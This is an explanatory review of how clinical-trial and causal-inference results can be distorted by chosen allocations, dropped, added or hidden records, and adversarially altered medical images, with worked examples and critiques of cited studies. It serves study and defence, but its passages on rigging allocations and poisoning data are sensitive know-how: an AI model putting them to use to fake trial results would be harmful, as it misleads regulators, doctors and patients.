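Researchers who have all their patients at the start can redraw the allocation until the imbalance falls below a preset limit. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro Junior and Branson, 2025) reports that such trials commonly accept only the best-balanced 1% or 0.1% of random allocations.

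In most trials patients arrive one at a time, so staff cannot compare whole allocations. Pocock and Simon (1975), in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors*, proposed giving each new patient the treatment that leaves the arms most alike on each factor separately, a method now known as minimisation. White and Freedman (1978), in *Allocation of patients to treatment groups in a controlled clinical study*, work through a cancer trial in which the next patient is a man of 58 with a stage T3, poorly differentiated tumour:

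| Patients already in the trial who are | On treatment A | On treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or under | 12 | 8 |
| Male | 11 | 12 |
| Stage T3 | 4 | 3 |
| Poorly differentiated | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 29 |

B has the lower total, so the new patient gets B. This simple rule minimises the sum of the squared differences. (Babaei's team add up absolute differences instead. By that measure the two choices tie, since each leaves a total imbalance of 8.)

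Anyone who knows these counts can work out the next treatment. Many trials therefore follow the rule only with some probability, such as 0.8, and otherwise assign the other treatment. The trialists surveyed in *Use of randomisation in clinical trials* used probabilities from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Four patients with the same average age

Suppose a diabetes drug does nothing, so each patient's later HbA1c is the same with or without it.

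| Patient | Age | Later HbA1c (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 8.4 |

There are six ways to give the drug to two of the four:

| Patients on the drug | Average age, drug and control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 60, 60 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 60, 60 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 60, 60 | −1.0 |
| 2 and 4 | 60, 60 | +1.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 50, 70 | −0.4 |
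| 3 and 4 | 70, 50 | +0.4 |

The first four allocations balance age perfectly, yet one makes the useless drug look excellent and another makes it look harmful. Adjusting for age would not change the result, because the groups do not differ in age.

The estimates from the balanced allocations still average to the right answer, because swapping the arms keeps the balance and reverses the error. An honest random draw is therefore as likely to err in the drug's favour as against it. But balancing age slightly increased the average squared error, from 0.39 across all six allocations to 0.50 across the four balanced ones. Age matters less here than whatever separates patient 1 from patient 2.

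*Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019) describes balancing covariates as an inescapable trade-off. Balancing covariates that predict the outcome improves precision, but balancing others can reduce it. Full randomisation has the smallest average error in the worst case, meaning the least favourable set of outcomes the patients could have. Babaei's team use "worst case" differently, holding the outcomes fixed and looking for the least favourable allocation.

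### How the search works

With arms of equal size, the error has a simple form. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of patient $i$'s two potential outcomes. Then

$$\text{estimate} - \text{ATE} = \bar\mu_{\text{treated}} - \bar\mu_{\text{control}} .$$

The error is therefore an imbalance in a quantity nobody can observe. An attacker can exaggerate the benefit by putting patients with high $\mu_i$ in the treatment arm while keeping the recorded covariates balanced.

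Babaei and colleagues write this as

$$A^* = \arg\max_A\ \big[\lambda\,\hat\tau(A) - U(A)\big],$$

where $A$ is an allocation, $\hat\tau(A)$ the effect the trial would then report, $U(A)$ its imbalance, and $\lambda$ the weight on the effect. Trying every allocation is impossible, since 100 patients can form two arms of 50 in about $10^{29}$ ways. The team rewrote the problem so that a standard solver for whole-number problems could handle it, and repeated the search with different values of $\lambda$ to trace the largest effect available at each level of balance.

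Minimisation needed an extra step because each assignment depends on the earlier ones. The team replaced the sequential procedure with a score that sums the differences in patient numbers between arms across every category of every covariate. They proved that minimising this score gives the same choice for each new patient, because a new patient changes the counts only in their own categories and the other categories don't affect the choice. They then found orders of arrival for which minimisation without a random element produced the worst allocations.

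An allocation counts as admissible if its imbalance exceeds the lowest possible value by less than a small fraction of the average imbalance, 2% in one experiment. The worst-case deviation factor is

$$\xi = \frac{\max \hat\tau - \min \hat\tau}{2\sigma},$$

where the maximum and minimum run over admissible allocations and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error under ordinary randomisation. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 points of HbA1c and admissible allocations of a useless drug give estimates from −0.6 to +0.6, then $\xi$ is 6.

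In the simulated infant dataset used for adversarial patients, some well-balanced allocations had errors above $6\sigma$. One had a larger error than any of a million random allocations. Both balancing methods were vulnerable, though minimisation slightly less so.

### Why more patients make the factor larger

The factor grew as the team included more children, and they conclude that a larger trial makes the vulnerability worse. That is true only if the error is measured in units of $\sigma$. Suppose $\mu_i$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and ignore the covariates. The worst assignment puts the half of patients with the highest $\mu_i$ in one arm, which creates an error of about $1.6s$ in points of HbA1c, however many patients there are. Ordinary random error is $2s/\sqrt N$ for $N$ patients, so the ratio of the worst error to the random error is about $0.8\sqrt N$, or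 8 for 100 patients and 16 for 400. The ratio grows only because the random error shrinks.

The same arithmetic limits what a better balancing method could achieve. If the balanced covariates explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in $\mu_i$, the ratio is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Covariates that explain half the variation reduce the ratio only from 16 to about 11. Babaei's team assume that researchers have recorded every important covariate, but even then patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Ranking balancing methods by $\xi$ and choosing the most robust, as they propose, may therefore help little.

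### An attacker without both outcomes

The $6\sigma$ result comes from an oracle, a search that uses both potential outcomes of every child, which nobody running a real trial would have. The team also tried a more realistic attack. They took 15 simulated versions of the dataset, allocated the children at random, and kept only the outcomes that a trial would have recorded. They used a neural network called GANITE to estimate the missing outcomes, then searched for the worst allocation using the recorded and estimated outcomes together.

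The resulting allocations had an average error of about $1.5\sigma$ when measured against the true outcomes, a fifth of the worst case. Genuine randomisation produces an error at least that large in about 13% of trials. For a drug with no effect, an error of $1.5\sigma$ would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about $2\sigma$, but it could push a weak real effect past that threshold.

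Even this attack is unrealistic, because it reallocates patients using outcomes from a trial that has already taken place, and real patients cannot go back and take the other treatment. An attacker would have to predict outcomes before allocation, or later change the records of who received which treatment.

However, prediction may be easier than it sounds, because the error depends on $\mu_i$. The attacker only needs to predict who will do well in general, not who will respond to the drug. Under the bell-curve assumption, a prediction that has a correlation of 0.2 with the part of $\mu_i$ that the balanced covariates don't explain produces about a fifth of the worst-case error. In a trial of 400 patients whose covariates explain half the variation, that error would be about $2.3\sigma$, enough to make a useless drug look effective. The prediction has to include information that the balanced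 covariates miss, such as how frail a patient looks to an experienced doctor.

### Honest chance and concealed allocation

Without an attacker, such an allocation is extremely unlikely. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of one beyond $6\sigma$ in either direction is about two in a billion. Balancing makes such errors even rarer if the covariates predict the outcome. *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (Li, Ding and Rubin, 2016) showed that in large trials, redrawing the allocation until the arms are balanced shrinks the part of the error related to the covariates and leaves the rest unchanged. If the balanced covariates explain half the variation, the typical error falls to about $0.7\sigma$.

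Babaei and colleagues leave the probability of drawing a worst case "out of the scope" of their article. They also dismiss extra randomness as "running away from the problem", because looser balance allows even worse allocations. Here they confuse which allocations are possible with how likely each one is. A random draw protects a trial because bad allocations, though numerous, are a tiny share of all the possible ones. The usual confidence interval already accounts for an unlucky draw, including imbalances in characteristics that nobody recorded.

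The protection disappears if someone can choose the allocation. A statistician who has every patient's covariates could choose among thousands of equally balanced allocations based on predicted outcomes, and still truthfully report excellent balance. An independent person can prevent this by fixing the balance limit in advance and then drawing at random from the allocations that meet it.

When patients arrive one at a time, the main safeguard is allocation concealment, which keeps the next assignment secret from the people enrolling patients. The protocol in *Individual patient data meta-analysis of acupuncture for chronic pain* requires that researchers can neither predict a patient's group before registering the patient nor change it afterwards, which blocks both of the attacker's options. Concealment differs from blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment and is impossible in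 some trials, such as many comparisons of surgery with drugs.

*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hernia trial from the 1990s in which concealment failed. Clinicians at first opened numbered, sealed envelopes to learn each patient's treatment. The new operation probably required a longer anaesthetic, which made it seem less suitable for older people. Among the 327 patients allocated by envelope, the median age was 59 in the new-operation arm and 63 in the control arm. For one clinician's patients, the medians were 33 and 69. After the trial switched to a central telephone service, the age differences became small enough to be due to chance. The investigators left the patients of three clinicians out of the final analysis.

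A balance check exposed this manipulation because the clinicians had selected patients by age, which the trial recorded. If they had selected by unrecorded frailty and kept age even across the groups, the allocation would have passed the same check. Babaei's team are therefore right that good balance cannot prove an allocation is sound, even though a search like theirs is an unlikely way for an allocation to be corrupted.

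Many trial reports don't let readers judge whether concealment was adequate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites an evaluation of more than 176,000 trials. The share reporting concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to only 19.3% in 2010–18, though some of the other trials may have concealed the allocation without mentioning it. The guideline also cites studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment found larger treatment effects than those with adequate concealment.

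### What the deviation index can show

To check a finished trial, Babaei's team propose the deviation index

$$\rho = \frac{|\text{error of this trial}|}{\text{largest error possible at the same balance}} .$$

A value near 1 would mean the trial had come close to the worst case. Neither quantity can be observed, so the analyst first estimates each patient's missing outcome with a model, then calculates the trial's apparent error and runs the search on the completed data.

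Suppose patients 1 and 3 received the drug in the four-patient trial. This is one of the two worst allocations, and its true index is 1. A model that uses only age fills in patient 1's untreated outcome from patient 2, who is also 50, and gets 8.0. It fills in the other three missing outcomes in the same way. In the completed data, every patient then has a benefit of 1.0, which matches the trial's result, so the apparent error is zero. The largest possible error also appears to be zero, because the model treats patients of the same age as interchangeable. The index therefore can't be calculated, because it would be zero divided by zero.

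The cancellation would be less exact in a larger trial, but the weakness would remain. If the arms differ in something the covariates miss, the difference will appear as a treatment effect in a model fitted to those arms, so a low index does not rule out a badly wrong answer. The denominator is also unreliable. When the team used estimated outcomes, the worst-case factor came out five times too small. They did not test whether the index separates manipulated trials from unmanipulated ones.

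A high index could still be a reason to look more closely, because it would mean that the model's estimate of the effect differs a lot from the simple comparison of arms. Analysts can also find such a difference by adjusting for covariates in the ordinary way. The index doesn't give the probability of such a result arising by chance. *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance* (Branson and Miratrix, 2019) presents a test that does. The test assumes that the treatment does nothing and compares the trial's result with the results other allocations with similar balance would have given. In the four-patient trial, two of the four balanced allocations give an effect of at least 1.0 in size, so the probability is one half and the result is unimpressive. But a rigged allocation in a large trial could give a tiny probability, and the test cannot distinguish such an allocation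 from a drug that works.

The record of how patients entered the trial can provide more direct evidence of cheating. Kennedy and colleagues plotted the order in which one surgeon recruited patients against their envelope numbers. The points would have formed a straight line if the surgeon had used the envelopes in order, but envelopes 3, 11 and 16 were missing, and patients 15 to 20 had received envelopes 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. Even a straight line would not have ruled out cheating, because a surgeon could have held the next envelope up to the light before deciding whether to enrol a patient.

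## How few records can change an estimated treatment effect?

The search for worst-case allocations kept every record and changed only who received the drug. Other methods keep the allocation fixed and count how few records someone would have to change, drop or add to alter the trial's conclusion. Sometimes a handful is enough. Tampering is one possible explanation for such a small count, but there are others.

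### Changing outcomes: the fragility index

Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, introduce their measure with an imaginary trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1 | 99 |
| Placebo | 9 | 91 |

If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (P = 0.02), so the result is statistically significant. If one more patient on the drug had had a heart attack, the count would be 2 against 9 and P would be 0.06. The result would no longer be significant, although the drug would still appear to prevent 78% of heart attacks. The fragility index is the smallest number of patients, in the arm with fewer events, whose outcome has to change from "no event" to "event" before P reaches 0.05, which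 is 1 in this trial.

Walsh's team calculated the index for 399 trials published in five leading medical journals between 2004 and 2010. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials that clearly reported how many patients they lost track of, that number exceeded the index. This comparison assumes the worst about the lost patients, and the share falls to 43% if one counts only those lost from the arm with fewer events. *The fragility index*, a later review of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a median of 2.

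One of Walsh's examples is LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. It reported 24% fewer deaths, with P = 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. But a P value of 0.04 was already weak evidence, and the index may not add much to it.

In *Dismantling the Fragility Index*, Potter (2020) argues that the index mostly adds confusion. Walsh and colleagues compare their small trial with one of 8,000 patients, in which 200 people on the drug and 250 on placebo have heart attacks. P is again 0.02, but losing significance would take about nine changed outcomes instead of one, so the larger trial seems less fragile. Potter calculated the probability that a treatment works given the data, and concluded that the index unfairly penalises small trials for reaching the same significance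 with fewer events. The ranking also depends on whether changed outcomes are measured as a number or as a share of patients. One patient is 0.5% of the 200 in the small trial, while nine are 0.1% of the 8,000 in the large one, so by share the large trial is more fragile.

Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, defend the general idea but accept that the index is closely related to the P value. Their own objection is that it depends on unusual patients. In a study that followed 1,629 American smokers, 24% of those who quit had died by 1992, compared with 18% of those who continued (P = 0.01). The index is 6, and all six changes have to be made to people who quit and died, who make up only 6% of the study. They therefore propose drawing groups of participants at random and finding the group size at which, for more than half of all possible groups,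 changing some members' outcomes could reverse the result. In this study, that size is 21.

The main problem with this result is that the analysis did not adjust for how many years each person had smoked. With that adjustment, P rises to 0.41 and there is little sign that quitting does harm. Neither number could reveal this problem, because a count of fragile outcomes measures how close a result is to a threshold, not whether the comparison was fair.

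### Dropping a small share of the data

The fragility index requires yes-or-no outcomes. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a test that works for most common estimates, searching for the small set of records whose removal changes the estimate most.

Trying every set is out of the question. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 records from 400, which at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. Their shortcut gives each record $n$ a weight $w_n$, equal to 1 if it is in the analysis and 0 if it is not, and approximates the estimated effect as

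$$\hat\tau(w) \approx \hat\tau + \sum_n (w_n - 1)\,\psi_n .$$

The influence score $\psi_n$ is the rate at which the estimate changes as record $n$ gains weight. In a trial with 200 treated patients, someone whose outcome is 2 units above the treated average has an influence score of about 2/200, so dropping that person lowers the estimate by about 0.01. The analyst calculates all the scores, sorts them, drops the records at one end of the list and reruns the analysis. If the conclusion changes, then dropping those records is enough to change it, even if the scores predicted the size of the change poorly. If the conclusion doesn't change, dropping a different set of records might still change it.

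Broderick and colleagues applied this to a randomised study of health insurance. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers surveyed winners and losers a year later, and about 23,000 people answered.

| Outcome | Effect of winning (standard error) | Records dropped to lose significance | Records dropped to reverse the sign |
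|---|---|---|---|
| Health good or better | 0.039 (0.008) | 163 (0.70%) | 286 (1.22%) |
| Health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 101 (0.43%) | 156 (0.67%) |
| Days in the past 30 when health did not limit activities | 0.381 (0.162) | 11 (0.05%) | 74 (0.34%) |

The effect in the second row is nearly six standard errors from zero, which is very hard to explain by chance, yet removing 156 of the respondents changes its sign. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed whether the loans seemed to raise or lower profits. Other results that the team examined held up even after the removal of 5% or 10% of the data.

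Dropping a small fraction of records can change an estimate substantially even in a large sample. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, which stays roughly constant as the number of records $N$ grows. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, dropping the 1% of records that push the estimate furthest in one direction moves it by about $0.027\sigma$ at any sample size. The usual margin of error, $1.96\sigma/\sqrt N$, shrinks as $N$ grows. The two are equal at about 5,400 records, and in larger studies dropping that 1% can move the estimate by more than the margin of error.

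For a trial with two equal arms, $\sigma$ is twice the standard deviation of the outcome. Dropping the 1% of patients who most influence the estimate can therefore erase an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, however many patients the trial has. Erasing an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would require dropping about 7% of patients. A result's robustness depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the variation between patients. The effects in Oregon were small partly because only about a quarter of the lottery winners had Medicaid by the end of the study.

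Dropping 1% of a study's records may erase its finding, but this is often not a fault in the study. In Walsh's imaginary trial of 8,000 patients, the drug group had 50 fewer heart attacks than the placebo group. Removing 53 placebo patients who had heart attacks, 0.7% of all patients, makes the benefit disappear, but those patients are the evidence that the drug works. Broderick and colleagues suggest more caution in applying such findings to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them, which seems about right.

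Treating a low count as a sign of fraud would be a worse mistake, because an honest trial of a drug with a small benefit will look fragile, while a trial with a large invented benefit will look robust.

### Adding records when patients were not randomised

An attacker can poison an analysis by dropping records or by adding them. In *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026), Kwangho Kim examines an attacker who can only add records to a dataset pooled from several hospitals or registries. The data are observational, meaning that doctors or patients chose the treatment and the analyst has to correct for that choice.

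A standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. Suppose patients of a certain type have a propensity score of 0.05, so only one in 20 receives the treatment. The one treated patient has to stand in for all 20, and therefore gets a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$. The augmented version, which Kim studies, combines these weights with models of the outcome. Each record gets a score

$$\varphi = \mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x) + \frac{T}{e(x)}\big(Y-\mu_1(x)\big) - \frac{1-T}{1-e(x)}\big(Y-\mu_0(x)\big),$$

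and the estimated ATE is the average score. Here $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, and $T$ and $e(x)$ are the treatment indicator and the propensity score, as before. The first two terms are the predicted benefit. The others correct it by the amount the prediction missed for this patient, multiplied by the patient's weight.

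Statisticians like this estimator because it is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it comes close to the right answer if either the propensity model or the outcome models are correct. This protects against an honest modelling mistake, but a treated patient of a rarely treated type with a bad outcome can still distort the estimate, because the formula multiplies the difference between that patient's actual and predicted outcomes by 20.

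### The catalogue and the greedy scan

An attacker who could add any record could produce any estimate, so the audit starts with a list of records that would pass ordinary checks. In Kim's experiments, each real patient's covariates appear in four candidate records, two treated and two untreated, with one outcome in each pair well below the prediction and the other well above it. These outcomes differ from the prediction by the 1st or 99th percentile of the real prediction errors, so about one real patient in 50 has an outcome at least that far from its prediction.

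The analyst also sets limits on where the records can come from. In Kim's small illustration, the attacker may use at most one candidate per patient profile, two per contributor, three per site and five in total. The limits have to be nested, with each contributor belonging to one site. If contributors work at several sites, the method below can fail.

With the fitted models held fixed, adding $k$ records to the original $n$ moves the estimate by

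$$\frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\varphi_j - \hat\tau).$$

Each record's pull, $\varphi_j - \hat\tau$, doesn't depend on the others. To find the worst case for a downward attack, the program sorts the candidates from the strongest downward pull to the weakest and accepts each one unless it would break a limit. Kim proved that the first $k$ accepted records lower the estimate at least as much as any other permitted set of $k$. If another permitted set leaves out one of these records, one can swap it in for a record with no stronger pull, and because the limits are nested, there is always such a swap that breaks none of them.

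### Six records or fifty-eight

Suppose a study has 400 records and an estimated effect of 0.5, and someone adds treated patients whose outcomes are 2 units below prediction and whose predicted benefit is also 0.5. The two columns differ only in the propensity score.

| | Propensity 0.05 | Propensity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a treated patient | 20 | 2 |
| Score of each added record | 0.5 − 40 = −39.5 | 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 |
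| Pull of each added record | −40 | −4 |
| Records needed to erase the effect | 6 | 58 |

With five records in the first column, the estimate falls to 0.5 − 200/405, or 0.006, and a sixth makes it negative. In a trial with equal arms, randomisation gives every patient a propensity of 0.5, so no record gets a weight above 2, which limits how much a few records can change the estimate.

It limits a record's weight but not its outcome. If the added outcomes could lie 10 units below their predicted values, 11 records would be enough in the trial and two in the observational study, so checks on the range of outcomes still matter. Kim's proof covers only added records, but editing existing ones takes about as much work. Lowering one treated patient's outcome by 2 lowers the average of a 200-patient arm by 0.01, so an attacker would need 50 such edits to lower it by 0.5.

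The figure of six is also too low for a real observational study, because an analyst would refit the models after the new records arrived. Suppose the data contained 20 patients of the rare type, one of them treated. Six more treated patients would raise the propensity from 5% to 27% and cut the weight from 20 to less than 4. The refitted outcome model would also predict worse results for such patients. In Kim's small illustration, two added records make the estimate negative if the models stay fixed, but it takes four after a complete reanalysis. In larger simulations with 5% added records, the estimate moved by 2.25 in the exact worst case for fixed models and by 0.51 after refitting.

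To choose records that still shift the estimated effect after the models are refitted, Kim adds a second term to each record's pull. This term estimates how the record would change the effect by changing the models. For single added records, the prediction had a correlation of 0.999 with the result of a full reanalysis. It is less reliable for many records at once, so the audit uses it to choose the records and then reruns the analysis to measure how much the estimate changes.

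### What the additions did to real and simulated data

Kim's main example with real data comes from the same long-running survey of American smokers that Alexander's team used. Among 1,566 participants, the analysis estimated that quitting smoking caused an extra weight gain of 3.40 kg over about ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records (1%) and refitting the model could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. Adding 2% could lower it by 2.02 kg or raise it by 2.22 kg. Adding 5%, or nearly 80 records, could lower it to about 0.04 kg, almost erasing the estimated effect.

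In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, the result depended on how well the treated and untreated groups overlapped. Overlap is poor when some types of patient almost always get the treatment and others almost never do.

| Overlap | Downward movement, 1% chosen records | Movement, 1% random records |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| Moderate | 0.413 | −0.001 |
| Poor | 1.761 | 0.001 |

The random records described plausible patients, whose ordinary prediction errors cancel out. Random additions also had almost no effect in a benchmark with real covariates and simulated outcomes. A test that adds random errors to a dataset would therefore understate how much an attacker could change the estimate by choosing the errors.

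Adding many copies of the single worst record moved the estimate less than adding records that describe different patients, because the refitted models soon adapt to the copies. With 2% added records and moderate overlap, the copies moved the estimate by 0.28 and the varied records moved it by 0.45. An attacker who wants to do the most damage therefore has no reason to add obvious duplicates.

Limits on how many records each contributor and site could add gave little protection once the model was refitted. In a simulated network of eight sites with 1,600 records, the attacker could at first add 80 records. Stricter rules allowed only 32 in total, with at most four per site and one per contributor. These rules reduced the worst-case change in the estimate by 60% when the model was held fixed, but the change after refitting fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. Evidently, the first 32 well-chosen records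 cause most of the change after refitting.

### Capping the weights

Large weights cause much of the problem, so an obvious remedy is to cap them. With a cap of 5, a treated patient with a propensity of 0.05 counts as 5 people instead of 20. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and 2% added records, the typical error fell from 1.37 without a cap to 0.27 with a cap of 5 and 0.22 with a cap of 3. The caps did not worsen the unattacked estimates, but both models were correct in these simulations. When the outcome model is wrong, a cap can introduce bias because it reduces the large weights that would have corrected the model's error.

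Capping the weights at 5 did much less on the smoking data. The original estimate barely changed, at 3.42 kg, and 16 added records could still lower it by 1.12 kg or raise it by 1.21 kg. About a quarter of the smokers quit, so a typical quitter had a weight of around 4 and the cap rarely applied. Most of the remaining effect must come from outcomes far from their predicted values. If the added records all had a weight of 5, the same outcomes in a trial with equal arms would have moved the estimate by roughly two fifths as much, or 0.45 kg.

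Capping the weights also let Kim prove an upper limit on how far an attack could move the estimate after refitting. None of 750 simulated attacks exceeded this limit, but it is far too loose to be useful. Even in the most favourable setting, it was typically about 10,900 times the actual movement, so an estimate that moved by 0.1 would have a limit of about 1,090.

Kim describes the audit as a measure of vulnerability, not a test for tampering. In the smoking study, the survey's estimate can move by 1.34 kg because of how the data and the estimator are built. It could move just as far if every participant's record were correct, so the result isn't evidence that any were altered. Finding altered records requires forensic checks of the data themselves.

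### Trials that borrow their control group

None of Kim's data came from a randomised trial. The main lesson is reassuring for an ordinary trial, but less so for one with an external control group, where everyone in the trial receives the new drug and the comparison patients come from a registry or an earlier study. Because randomisation doesn't fix the weights in this design, the analyst has to estimate how likely a person with given covariates is to be in the trial rather than the external group, and then weight the external patients so that they resemble the trial patients.

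Suppose 100 patients take the drug. A common choice of weight for an external patient is $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is now the probability of being in the trial, and these weights add up to about 100. One added record with $e = 0.95$ has a weight of 19, so it would make up 19/119, or 16%, of the weighted control group. If its outcome is 2 units below the control average, the average falls by 0.32 and the drug looks better by the same amount. A record with the same outcome but $e = 0.5$ would shift the result by only 0.02.

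This arithmetic holds the models fixed, so it overstates the danger in the same way as the six-record example. Kim's experiments did not include such a trial. The design is still worrying because the records come from organisations outside the trial's own monitoring, and their outcomes are usually known before anyone selects them. An attacker could therefore change the estimate by choosing among real patients, without inventing any.

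### Hiding values instead of changing them

An attacker can also mislead an analysis by withholding true values, without adding or altering any data. This is called *adversarial missingness*. *Deception by Omission* (2023) introduced the idea for data that carry a cryptographic signature from their source. Withholding a value would not break the signature as altering it would. A well-chosen pattern of blanks could make a program that learns causes and effects from data miss a particular causal link.

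That work assumed that the analyst handles missing values in one particular way. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to more common methods: dropping every incomplete record, filling a gap with the column's average, and predicting the missing value from the other columns. There are too many possible patterns of gaps to search them all, so they trained a model that gives each value a probability of being hidden. An inner calculation repeats the analyst's steps, and an outer one adjusts the probabilities to bring the analyst's result close to the attacker's goal while hiding few values.

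In one illustration, two covariates both help predict a yes-or-no label. The attacker hides the first covariate in 8.4% of the records, and the analyst fills the gaps with the average. The fitted model then gives that covariate a weight near zero (P = 0.688), so a real predictor looks useless. The model's accuracy falls only from 83.6% to 83.1%, which would probably not raise suspicion. On real datasets, including one of Californian house prices, the attack made significant predictors look insignificant with fewer than 20% of values missing.

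When the analyst drops incomplete records, hiding a single value has the same effect as deleting the whole row, so the Oregon results apply directly, and 11 blanks could be enough to remove the significance of one outcome. Outcomes are the easiest values to hide in a trial. For example, a trial might compare a new diabetes drug with a standard one that works equally well, with 100 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point in HbA1c at follow-up. If someone loses the ten highest results on the new drug and the ten lowest on the standard one, the remaining averages will differ by about 0.4 points in the new drug's favour, which is usually enough for significance. Filling each gap with the arm's average would preserve the false difference and make it look more precise. Predicting the missing values from the covariates would correct only the part of the bias that the covariates explain.

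Ten missing results out of 100 would not look strange, because trials lose patients even when nobody tampers with the data. Nobody can tell from the remaining data why the results are missing, because the reason may depend on the missing values themselves. Koyuncu and colleagues tested defences that estimate how much each record helps or harms a model, and found them ineffective. Those defences were designed to catch bad records that an attacker has inserted, whereas here every record left in the dataset is genuine.

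## Who would alter clinical data to fool a model, and has it happened?

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that many people in health care have a reason to carry out such attacks, because small changes to data can sway decisions about payment, insurance cover and drug approval in their favour. US insurers already use software to check claims for fraud, and regulators have shown interest in letting models measure trial outcomes. Whoever supplies the data to such a model may profit from a particular result.

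### Billing as a precedent

The main evidence from Finlayson and colleagues is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one the patient received. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, cites the example of a follow-up visit billed as a comprehensive visit by a new patient. That claim is false, but Finlayson and colleagues also describe a case in which every submitted code is true. The Endocrine Society, a US medical association, advised doctors on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. This small edit changes the insurer's decision even though the patient is the same.

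They expect such behaviour to escalate as insurers add checks. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could first send photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the dermatologist could add adversarial noise to real photographs of the patient's mole.

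Upcoding shows that people shape data to suit payment rules, but not that they would take the later steps. Responses to financial incentives also vary. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* found only a marginal change in coding in Norway when the share of hospital funding tied to activity changed by 20 percentage points. That result pools many hospitals and diagnoses, so the effect could have been larger in some of them.

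### Who could gain from altering a trial?

The sums at stake in a trial can be much larger than a doctor's bill. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues cited an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned as much as $1.67 billion four years after approval. Small changes can decide whether a trial meets its cut-off. If a trial of 100 patients needs 30 tumour responses and has 27, three altered scans would be enough. In a single-arm trial, blinding gives no protection because everyone receives the drug, so an attacker can alter any follow-up scan. Some researchers might also "adjust" a borderline result because they believe the product will save lives, rather than out of greed.

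| Who | What they could alter, and when | Possible gain | A simpler way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site staff | Notes at recruitment, scans or readings at follow-up | Payment for each patient enrolled, or a place for a patient they want to help | Type a false value |
| Sponsor | Follow-up scans or the dataset, before the analysis | Approval of the drug | Leave out awkward patients |
| Vendor of a model | The data that test the model | Sales or investment | Publish only the favourable tests |
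| Participant | Questionnaire answers or readings from a wearable device, at recruitment or follow-up | Access to a new drug, or payment | Lie about symptoms |
| Outside intruder | Files in transit between systems, at any stage | Ransom, sabotage or a bet on the sponsor's shares | Steal or encrypt the data |

The last column shows the main weakness of the incentives argument when applied to trials. If staff enter the measurements, a site worker who wants a tumour to measure 34 mm instead of 36 mm can just type 34. Adversarial noise becomes worthwhile only when a model produces the decisive number and other checks would catch a cruder fraud. For example, X-rays and retinal photographs are often distinctive enough to identify the patient, so a sponsor that substituted another patient's scan would risk discovery, whereas noise leaves the identifying features in place. An attacker could also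 choose borderline scans, on which specialists already disagree, so a second reading would prove little.

### Making a model look better than it is

Most attacks in the research literature make a model fail. In *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023) instead altered data to make a model appear to succeed, which they call an enhancement attack. It is a form of data poisoning because it changes the training data as well as the test data.

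The researchers used brain scans from 245 people, of whom 117 had no diagnosis, 46 had schizophrenia, 44 had bipolar disorder and 38 had ADHD. For each person, they measured how closely activity rose and fell together in every pair of 268 brain regions, which gave 35,778 numbers. Models that sorted people into the four groups were right about 50% of the time. Giving everyone the most common label, "no diagnosis", would have been right 48% of the time.

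The attack sets aside a few people, trains a model on the rest, and then nudges the numbers of those set aside so that the model classifies them correctly. It repeats this until it has altered everybody. For a logistic model with two groups, labelled $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, the change to person $i$ is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \lambda\, y_i\, \frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

where $w$ is the list of weights learned without person $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the nudge. This is an evasion attack run backwards. The weights hardly change when a few people leave the training data, so everyone with the same label moves in nearly the same direction. The file then contains a consistent pattern that any later model can learn.

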